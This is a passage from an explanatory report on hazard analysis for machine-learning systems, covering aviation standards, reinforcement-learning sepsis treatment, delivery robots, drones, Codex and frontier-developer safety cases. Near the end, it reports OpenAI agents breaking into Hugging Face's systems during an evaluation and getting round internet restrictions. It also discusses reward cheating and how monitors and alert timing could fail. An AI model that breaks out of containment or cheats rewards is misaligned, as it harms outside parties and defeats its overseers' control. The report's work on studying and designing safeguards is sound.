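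EASA sorts these systems into levels from 0 to 3 according to how people and the system share the work. These levels are easily confused with assurance levels, which would still depend on the effects of a failure. A system that only advises a pilot could have a low level on EASA's scale and still contribute to a serious accident.

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system is for, where it may operate, what it should not be used for, and what risk it introduces, and that they settle such questions before discussing its approval in detail. The answers would give a team much of what it needs before training. But EASA's list also includes validation evidence, which a team can only have after training, so the advice does not require hazard analysis to come first.

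The order of steps is clearer in an earlier project by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Between 2020 and 2021, they refined a W-shaped development process. Engineers first allocate system requirements to the learned component, then prepare the data and train the model. They verify the trained model in the middle of the W, before building it into aircraft software and testing it again.

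### The joint standard and its limits

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the industry's own standard together, so it will have two names, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee began work in 2019 and presented its seventh draft in slides for the US Federal Aviation Administration, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

The draft still requires a functional hazard assessment. Engineers must also set system-level requirements to guide the component's performance, data and development process. As with ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, the component's developers get their requirements from the engineers of the larger system. The severity of a failure then determines which objectives the developers must meet and what evidence they must produce.

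The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any learned item that needs a level above C. The sign reader that only advises the pilot or applies the brakes would therefore be eligible, but the one that guides an autonomous aircraft would not, at least as a single network.

Designers might try to bring a level B function within the standard by dividing it between two level C networks. The slides do not address this. If certification authorities allowed it, independence between networks would matter even more than in the sign reader, because a shared error could have worse consequences.

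The first edition also leaves out human factors, although the sign reader's level C depends on how the pilot responds. The committee has started separate work on human factors. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

SAE International and EUROCAE take a performance-based approach, in which safety in machine learning means meeting thresholds for acceptable error. This is reasonable if the thresholds come from the hazard assessment, because the component's developers can then test against them without analysing the whole aircraft. The sign reader shows how easily a team can complete most of the paperwork without basing the threshold on that assessment.

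The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. The web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now gives target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and 30 June 2027 for a companion document on use cases.

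## Sepsis treatment: turning clinical hazards into a reward function

The first joint aviation standard will not cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Developers write a reward function, which gives points for outcomes, rather than specifying the right action for each situation. Training then searches for the behaviour that earns the most points. If the reward function omits a hazard, the program loses no points for behaviour that leads to it.

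Researchers at Imperial College London used this approach to recommend treatment for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Safety engineers from York joined after the team had built its first program, so the case shows how much a late hazard analysis can change.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can lead to organ failure, but so can too much fluid, and excessive blood pressure can cause bleeding or a stroke. Nobody has established the best combination of doses.

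The AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. They trained it on records of 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one American hospital, from the public MIMIC-III database. For each four-hour period, the program assigns the patient to one of a fixed set of states, based on 48 recorded items such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. It then selects one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The program gains 100 points if the patient survives to 90 days and loses 100 if the patient dies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and they trained the program to find the policy with the highest expected score.

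The program learned entirely from what doctors had done and what happened to their patients. In records of 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues found the lowest death rate among patients whose doctors had happened to give roughly the doses the program recommended. This does not establish that the recommendations save lives, because doctors and the program may agree most often on the patients who are easiest to treat. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, 2019) questioned the claim that the policy is optimal. Komorowski's team has published a more detailed account, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

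The team planned to try the program in British hospitals, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. All the safety results below come from old records.

### What the problem definition left out

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, found gaps in how the designers defined the problem. The program's mathematical model treats a patient's current state as containing everything relevant to the next decision. The program therefore ignores earlier states and could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which doctors normally avoid.

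Hospital computers also do not record every way a patient loses fluid, so the program might recommend more fluid for a patient whose doctor can see he already has too much. It might also act on an implausible blood test result that a doctor would dismiss as a sampling error.

An analyst could find these gaps from the program's inputs and the definition of a state, without running the program. Listing the losses could reveal another gap in the reward function, which gives the same 100 points for a patient who survives with a stroke or failed kidneys as for one who recovers fully.

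The AI Clinician only advises, and a doctor makes the final decision. Habli and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. The program adds little if the doctor works out the treatment independently, but she is not much of a safeguard if she accepts its advice without doing so.

### Sudden changes of dose

Two papers tested the warning about vasopressors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) measured the sudden changes and altered a program to reduce them. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) added a hazard analysis. Both adapted an earlier neural-network program that had learned from the same database. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (by its developers, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had described that program's policies as similar to doctors' in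 important respects.

Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied SHARD, the guide-word technique from the mammography project, to vasopressor delivery. They identified six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change between consecutive doses, and a delay. They skipped the guide word *early* because researchers are still studying whether earlier treatment helps, although that uncertainty would normally be a reason to keep a possible hazard on the list.

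The analysts then worked backwards through the clinical workflow and listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, including a kinked drip line, a nurse's miscalculation and a doctor who accepts bad advice. Only five of the 19 concern how the developers built the model.

As a safeguard, the workflow has the doctor write down a dose before seeing the program's recommendation and then make the final decision. In a trial, researchers could compare her initial and final doses to see how much the program had influenced her.

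The main safety requirement was for sudden changes in the recommended dose to be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive steps. For comparison, doctors usually consider a dose above 0.5 high. The table gives the results for 2,160 test patients, along with each policy's estimated value, which is the average reward it would earn.

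| Policy | Patients with a sudden change | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) | 7.16 |
| Original program | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Modified program | 170 (8%) | 8.07 |

Jia and colleagues gave the program an extra input, the change from the previous dose. They also modified the error that training minimises by adding a penalty for sudden dose changes. They made both alterations at once, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

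They consider the requirement met, although the modified program makes sudden changes for almost three times as many patients as doctors do. Nobody had defined "close". The threshold also misses some large changes. The five vasopressor levels have typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between none and the highest level exceeds 0.75. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it is neither penalised nor counted. Charts in the 2020 paper do suggest that the recommendations became smoother overall.

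The modification also reduced the program's estimated advantage over doctors by about three-quarters, from 3.74 points to 0.91. The two values appear comparable because the penalty was part of the training error, not the reward. Either some of the benefit depended on abrupt changes, or the estimate for the original program included a benefit that did not exist. We cannot determine from old records which explanation is correct.

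### Four hazardous scenarios

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the AI Clinician itself. Following AMLAS principles, they used clinicians' opinions and the medical literature to define four scenarios in which a patient gets too much or too little of either treatment. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Blood pressure means the average pressure in the arteries, and central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in circulation.

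| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Decision points with this condition | Doctors made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 (2.9%) | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor level (above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
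| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 (0.06%) | 356 (53.8%) |
| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The highest fluid level (above 240 mL per hour) | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Across 984,269 decision points, Festor and colleagues counted 21,489 hazardous decisions by doctors (2.2%) and 20,079 hazardous recommendations by the original AI Clinician. The program did better than doctors in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C was not statistically significant. (The doctors' figures in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions fall under both A and C, but this overlap can explain at most 356 of the difference, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

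The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios, and retrained the program. They had found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change the policy. The retrained program made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original program. These counts come from the training data, so they do not show how the program would perform on new patients.

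Scenario A makes up about 70% of the doctors' hazardous decisions, some of which may have been correct. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill by other measures. The data probably also include some dying patients, despite efforts to exclude them. In scenario B, some patients with a brain haemorrhage may have needed unusually high blood pressure. The comparison therefore probably overstates how often doctors endangered patients.

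### Why values of 99.5 and 90 are not comparable

The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy and 90 for the retrained one. These values use different reward functions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much performance was lost in exchange for safety. The retrained policy's value includes the 30-point penalties, so it would be lower even if the same patients survived.

The published value of 90 for the retrained program is consistent with either penalties or more deaths. If the program saves as many patients as the original but incurs about one penalty for every three patients, the penalties subtract an average of 9.5 points per patient, which lowers the value from 99.5 to 90. If it incurs no penalties, the lower value means that more patients die. With 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death, 95% of patients survive at a value of 90, compared with 99.75%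 at 99.5.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties were bound to lower the value, but conclude that retraining improved safety while maintaining performance. To support that conclusion, they would need to score both policies on survival alone and count the hazardous recommendations separately.

The estimates are also hard to believe as measures of survival. About 19% of the patients in the original study's MIMIC-III data died within 90 days, so doctors should score around 60 on the original scale, but the 2022 estimate for them is 0. Unless the team changed the scale, the program's estimate of 99.5 would mean that it saves almost everyone.

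### Penalties, limits and forbidden actions

The retrained program made 94% as many hazardous recommendations as the original. A penalty lowers the expected reward for a hazardous action, but the program will still learn to recommend that action if the expected benefit is large enough. On the original reward scale, raising a patient's chance of survival by 15 percentage points is worth 30 points. The program could therefore recommend a hazardous action if it estimated an improvement of more than 15 percentage points, even if the estimate came from very few patients.

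The program may also lack the information it needs to avoid the penalty. If one of its states includes both patients with a blood pressure of 50 and patients with a blood pressure of 60, it has to recommend the same action for all of them, although scenario A applies only to those at 50. A larger penalty would not help it tell them apart.

Engineers could instead forbid the actions. Each scenario is a simple condition on recorded values, so a few lines of ordinary code could check every recommendation and replace a forbidden one with the best permitted alternative. The code would rule out the highest vasopressor level in scenario B and the highest fluid level in scenario D. Even for a patient who met both conditions, 16 of the 25 actions would remain available. This would eliminate hazardous recommendations, as the team defined them.

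But a prohibition applies even to patients for whom the forbidden action is right. Under scenario A, the program could never recommend leaving a dying patient's low blood pressure untreated. A prohibition also needs an exact threshold, but Festor and colleagues note that medicine has no clear cut-off for low blood pressure. Since a doctor makes the final decision, the program could withhold a forbidden recommendation and explain why, without substituting another.

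Constrained reinforcement learning is a compromise between penalising violations and prohibiting them. As *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* describes it, developers assign a separate cost to violations, and training maximises the reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a program can satisfy it even if a few patients suffer many violations.

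*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets an explicit limit of 8.5 mmol/L on sepsis patients' blood lactate, because high lactate is a sign that tissues are not getting enough oxygen. The paper justifies the figure partly as a way to avoid restricting the policy too much during training. Software can block a dose directly but can influence lactate only through treatment, so whether the limit protects a patient depends on how well the program predicts the treatment's effect.

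### What late analysis could and could not repair

The teams could add an input, introduce penalties and retrain cheaply because the records already existed. A carmaker that found a missing hazard at the same stage might have to pay for new test drives.

The records also limited the teams. Festor and colleagues had to define their scenarios from the data available, so they used central venous pressure, which they call a poor measure of fluid volume, and left out more loosely defined hazards, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to someone with heart failure. An early analysis could have shown which requirements the hospitals' existing records would never support, although it could not have improved those records.

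An early analysis might have made the most difference to the list of actions. The program chooses a dose level at each step, and nothing stops it from going straight from no dose to the highest. If its designers had started with the hazard of a sudden change, they could have limited the actions to "one level up", "one level down" and "no change". This would have prevented the jump without the need for a penalty. Doctors might still have wanted an exception for a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing.

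The program updates its advice in four-hour steps, so it does not inform most changes to the vasopressor dose. The blood level of a common vasopressor halves within minutes or even seconds, and Jia and colleagues point out that nurses usually adjust the dose at the bedside.

### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

A program that learns by trial and reward in a simulator has no fixed dataset to specify. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* therefore keeps the six stages of AMLAS but replaces the datasets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see while building the system. The data requirements apply to the simulator, which must reproduce the real machine's movements and sensors and cover its operating domain.

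The demonstration uses a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle that has to get past an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. A HAZOP indicated that about 20 time steps in these zones would put the goods at substantial risk. The developers rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to its destination and penalized it 0.1 for each step in a zone and 10 for a collision. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. This is presumably a misprint, since the vehicle learned to avoid collisions, but the same error in the code would have produced a dangerous vehicle.

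The vehicle passed the developers' 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran 500 more and then tested it from starting positions close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Random starts (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 steps in the zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
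| Collides in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The paper concludes that the vehicle fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and recommends going back to revise the plans. The shortfall in arrivals is small enough to be due to chance. The results for the zones are more worrying than the paper suggests, because the limit of 20 steps applies to each mission and the team reports only averages. If half the missions spent 0 steps in the zones and half spent 31, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would break the limit.

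### RL-STPA: a drone in the wind

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to trained networks, whose internal decisions analysts cannot separate into individual commands. They start with a trained program and a purpose for the analysis, and define losses and hazards as in standard STPA. They then divide the mission into phases instead of drawing a control structure, and test the program in each phase under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and slow motors. They study the recorded paths to find unsafe actions and their causes. They use the results to set operating limits and improve the training, then retrain the program and repeat the analysis.

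They demonstrate this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The drone flew past a single tree 20 times at each wind speed. Every flight succeeded in still air and at 2.25 metres per second, but the success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Even in still air, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, a hazard that the 100% success rate did not reveal.

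Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. This conclusion conflicts with their own separation limit. Twenty flights without a failure are also weak evidence, since the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence).

In response, the team added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but it does not report whether these changes worked. It could have done both before the first training run, because the separation limit was among the mission's requirements and wind is an obvious hazard for an outdoor drone. But the team could have learned only by testing the trained drone how sharply its performance drops as the wind rises from 4.5 to 9 metres per second.

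Leaving out the control structure also hides part of the remedy. If the drone may fly only in light wind, somebody has to measure the wind and refuse to launch when it is too strong. A standard STPA would have included that person and examined what could lead them to launch anyway.

### Strict order or alternation

Jia and colleagues argue that safety work must proceed alongside design, rather than after it, because "there is no simple linear ordering" of the tasks. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* is more definite about what comes first. The team sets safety requirements before building the model and returns to them if the model fails.

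Alternation is hard to avoid in reinforcement learning because developers cannot foresee every way a program might earn its reward. The delivery vehicle, for example, might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. Habli and colleagues go further and argue that developers cannot fully resolve safety questions before a system is in use.

Even so, a team can identify the main hazards before training. In these cases, people could have identified sudden dose changes, collisions and flying too close to a tree without a trained program, though they needed one to find out how often these hazards occurred and under what conditions. A team should therefore use an analysis before training to choose the inputs, actions and time steps, but can set the size of a penalty later by experiment.

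Alternation also needs a stopping rule, or a team can keep adjusting a program until the results look good enough. If Jia and colleagues had decided beforehand that no more than 4% of patients could have a sudden dose change, the modified program, at 8%, would have needed another round of work.

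## General-purpose models: hazard analysis when the model precedes its use

The designers of the AI Clinician knew before training that it would recommend doses for patients with sepsis. A company that trains a large language model seldom knows its uses in such detail. The same model may write software, summarise medical notes or answer legal questions, and other companies choose many of these uses after training.

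Developers training a general-purpose model have no starting point for deriving requirements, because nobody has yet fixed its operating domain, its users or the safeguards around it. The warehouse team, by contrast, knew its vehicle's speed, brakes and second sensor, so it could work out that the camera had to detect people 4 metres away. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot tell from the model alone which errors matter, because a wrong number that is harmless in a poem may be fatal in a prescription.

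### Codex: measuring the model first

OpenAI made Codex, an early language model for writing software, by training one of its GPT models further on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, included a short hazard analysis of the finished model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) then set out the method in full.

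In the hazard analysis of Codex, researchers measured what the model could do before they looked for hazards. They acknowledged that this order "may seem counter-intuitive". Analysts normally know roughly what a system can do and how it fails, but nobody knew this about a model that writes code. The researchers found that Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It never produced correct code for processes that run at the same time and must be synchronised. It could write a single function or module, but not a large system made of several.

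The team then analysed the hazards of offering Codex through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. They defined four losses:

- **L1, direct harm:** physical or psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, or denial of important services
- **L2, incitement, manipulation or radicalisation:** the model's output drives someone to harm themselves or others
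- **L3, discriminatory harm:** the output contributes to systematic harm against a group
- **L4, consequential error:** people or institutions make damaging mistakes because of false information

They looked for sources of hazards in six areas: the model's applications, its alignment (how far it does what the user intends), the design of the surrounding system, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects.

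Each hazard was rated for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two ratings together determine what the company should do. The table lists Khlaaf and colleagues' three example hazards.

| Hazard | Rating before controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses Codex to build a dangerous system, such as a weapon | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
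| Codex writes code that treats some groups unfairly | 2B: unacceptable, stop and fix immediately | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
| Codex continues a programmer's faulty code with more faulty code | 2B: unacceptable, stop and fix immediately | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |

The controls proposed in the first row were to limit the number of requests and the generation of helper functions. These would make a weapon harder to build but no less deadly once built, so they should reduce the probability of harm, not its severity. Yet with the controls in place, the severity rating drops from catastrophic to major and the probability rating stays the same, perhaps because it was already at the bottom of the scale.

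That probability was low because Codex's abilities were still limited. If the probability rose one step, from improbable to remote, the hazard would become undesirable, and another step would make it unacceptable. Khlaaf and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models improved, so they asked for continuous evaluation. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The Codex ratings can't be used to assess such a system, because they were based on a model that made mistakes with four variables.

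Most of the team's recommendations concern the system around the model. They include documenting the model's limits, filtering its outputs, checking its suggestions with conventional code-analysis tools, and highlighting generated code so that programmers don't accept it unread. The team could not say how much each measure would reduce the risk, although its examples include revised ratings.

A few recommendations concern the training data. For instance, developers could remove software libraries from the data if they make deepfakes easier to produce or security flaws easier to exploit. This data requirement comes from a hazard, like the warehouse team's requirement for images of crouching people. But OpenAI had already trained Codex, so it would have had to retrain the model to benefit. Khlaaf and colleagues list removing the libraries as a long-term measure.

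### From losses to capability thresholds

OpenAI has since organised its risk assessment around capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a system with High capability, and a system with Critical capability needs further safeguards.

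A finding has firmer consequences under the thresholds than under the Codex ratings, but the thresholds cover fewer losses. The framework prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A biased hiring tool would be unlikely to qualify, since discrimination in hiring is neither new nor instantaneous. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework, although manipulation was one of the four losses in 2022.

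Other developers have adopted similar policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares three of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development.

Developers use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, but they still have to work out how harm could occur. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting for this purpose, but describe no systematic method. He argues that without one, nobody can be highly certain that a safety case covers every significant risk. This is fair, but a systematic method does not provide that certainty either, since the MammoBot team used two and still left out the carer.

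### The developer as part of the system

If nobody knows a model's uses, analysts can still examine the company that trains it, because its teams, data sources and approval procedures exist before the model does. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried this by applying STPA, the control-based method used for MammoBot, to three systems:

- a linear regression model that warns Dutch doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies before they suspect it
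- a reinforcement learning program, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without asking anyone
- text-to-image models, which are generative transformer or diffusion models that some artists use to storyboard videos

For each case, they drew three control structures with different boundaries, nine in all. Most of the structures for development have people at the top. For the sepsis model, a data collection team, a data processing team and the hospital's database manager control the dataset. The "commands" here are decisions, such as which variables to include, and the feedback includes evaluation results and messages between teams.

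The hazards include a model that misses its performance requirements, a model that doctors cannot interpret, and a video that spreads false and harmful information. Rismani and colleagues trace them to three types of unsafe control action: a malfunctioning controller, a poor design decision or misuse by a person, and a communication failure.

For the sepsis model, the data processing team might make the poor design decision to include clinical variables that already reveal a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, such as whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. The model could then score well on old records by detecting that a doctor was worried. In use, it would not raise an alert until a doctor was already worried, so it would not help the baby. A test on more records of the same kind would not expose the problem. Before training, the team can invert this unsafe decision into a requirement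 that the data exclude any variable doctors record because they suspect sepsis.

The text-to-image case shows how a requirement can get lost inside a company. A responsible-AI analyst, who looks for possible harms, gives safety requirements for the training data to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists. The data scientists don't report back, so the analyst cannot tell whether they followed the requirements. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need a formal approval step for data quality. They also consider an analyst who has too little time to review the dataset before launch, a problem the company can fix only by changing its schedule.

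Anyone can do this part of the analysis before training, but it does not fully replace knowledge of the application. In the two medical cases, the purpose was already fixed. For the text-to-image models, Rismani and colleagues chose storyboarding, and their losses (creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation) follow from that choice. An analyst who considered people faking photographs of a politician would have started with different losses and probably asked for different data.

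Rismani and colleagues set out to test whether STPA's concepts apply to AI, and found that they do with few changes. They did not compare their results with those of an ordinary review or test whether the proposed constraints prevent harm. They note that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits a manager and a dataset better than two colleagues who make a decision together.

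### STPA inside a frontier developer

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also use these models themselves, often to write code. This gives analysts a definite application to study. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) drew the system boundary around such a company. They used public documents to combine the practices of several developers into one generic company. They rejected guide-word analysis partly because it assumes well-defined steps, each with a clear design intent.

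One of their eight hazards is that the company's safeguards do not match what the model can do or how independently it acts. They derive two constraints from it. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities, and if they fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. A company could adopt both constraints before training, whatever its customers later do with the model. But neither constraint defines a match, so the company would still need to define one with measurements and limits, as the MammoBot team did for a "stable" posture.

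The analysis also reveals timing problems. A command to stop the model may come too late even if everyone acts correctly, because an alert waits in a queue or a decision needs approval. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's published target is to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern. If staff then cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for about an hour. Whether that is short enough depends on what the model can do in an hour, just as a safe detection distance depends on a vehicle's speed.

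Replacing a model can create the mismatch immediately, because staff may have tuned the monitoring and review rules to the old model, and the new one makes different mistakes or works faster. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published frameworks name someone with authority to expand a model's use but nobody with authority to restrict it. They claim only that outsiders cannot tell whether companies have such a person.

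These hazards concern queues, job descriptions and update schedules, which capability tests do not cover. Mylius likewise recommends STPA as a complement to capability thresholds and model evaluations, or as a check on their coverage. He argues that a deployed model works alongside input filters, output monitoring, identity checks and incident procedures, and that these can interact in ways nobody would notice by examining each alone.

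Neither paper establishes how often the hazards occur. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and deliberately did not estimate severity or likelihood. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure from the same documents. They also used a language model to propose many of the candidate scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered.

Carlucci and colleagues' choice of boundary also limits which losses they analyse. They include the developer's own losses, such as losing proprietary information or control of its code, but treat loss of life outside the company as a loss for society, a larger system that they do not analyse. A developer could therefore satisfy their constraints on internal use and still sell a model that harms a customer's patients.

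### Safety cases before training continues

During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI paused some of its training after each incident.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

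The documentation would cover alignment training, in which developers repair tasks that let a model earn rewards by cheating; containment, which means isolating the model and the computers it runs on; and monitoring, which means detecting dangerous actions during training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

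*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes how the review would work. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

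The dissenting report could reveal hazards that the safety case missed, but only if the dissenter has a good way to look for them. The guidelines mostly prescribe safeguards, so Mylius's complaint about unsystematic hazard identification still applies.

OpenAI's practice changed considerably within the year. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* had applied its systemic risk assessment to models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. OpenAI also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

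These are the company's own descriptions, but outsiders may soon be able to check some of them. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will examine models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they do not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

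OpenAI now wants other developers to accept a similar obligation. It has proposed common standards requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom. The proposal leaves open who would enforce these standards.

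OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers can calculate perplexity without knowing how a model will be used, which makes it convenient for general-purpose models but also means that it does not identify any particular loss that a model could cause. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

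### Per application or per model?

Many safety engineers hold that only an application can have a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act similarly starts from the intended purpose. The underlying argument, which the Carnegie Mellon textbook makes about learned models in general, is that a model by itself cannot hurt anyone.

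A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes with a general-purpose model could follow this approach (the figures are invented). The hazard is that a doctor prescribes from a summary that omits a serious drug allergy. Each year the hospital summarises the notes of 5,000 patients with such allergies, and it accepts one harmful prescription in ten years, or one per 50,000 summaries. If every omission leads to a dangerous prescription and a pharmacist catches 99 of every 100, the model may omit the allergy from one summary in 500. By the 3/p rule, about 1,500 varied test summaries with no omissions would support that limit.

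The hospital might also find it cheaper to have an ordinary program copy the allergies from the patient's record to the top of each summary, so the doctor would not depend on the model for them.

So a useful hazard analysis is possible even though the model came first. But the hospital cannot choose the original training data, and it has to repeat its tests whenever the developer replaces the model. If the hospital trains the model further on its own notes, it regains some influence, because it can use the hazard analysis to decide which notes to include.

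The opposing position is that training is itself a hazardous operation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training as development. OpenAI says, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, that as models become more capable, the risks of "developing and testing them internally also grow". One Anthropic document contains both positions. It adopts the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case, which refers to "a given application in a given environment", and a few lines later describes the ideal conclusion as a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

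The textbook's argument supports hazard analysis of some training runs, because a model that can run code or use tools during training may be able to affect the outside world. A model that only predicts text during training has much less opportunity to do so. Whether a training run needs its own hazard analysis therefore depends on what the model can access during the run.

A training run also has the features that a general-purpose model lacks. Its engineers know where it takes place, who supervises it, what the computers are connected to and which safeguards are in place. They can derive requirements from a hazard in the usual way, as in this illustration:

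- **Loss:** damage to computers that belong to other people
- **Hazard:** a model in training can send commands to computers outside the research environment
- **System safety requirement:** no command from the model reaches an outside computer
- **Allocated requirement (network):** block every outgoing connection, whatever the model does

Like the warehouse fence, the remedy does not depend on the model's accuracy or good behaviour. OpenAI had the same aim when it decided to train without live internet access.

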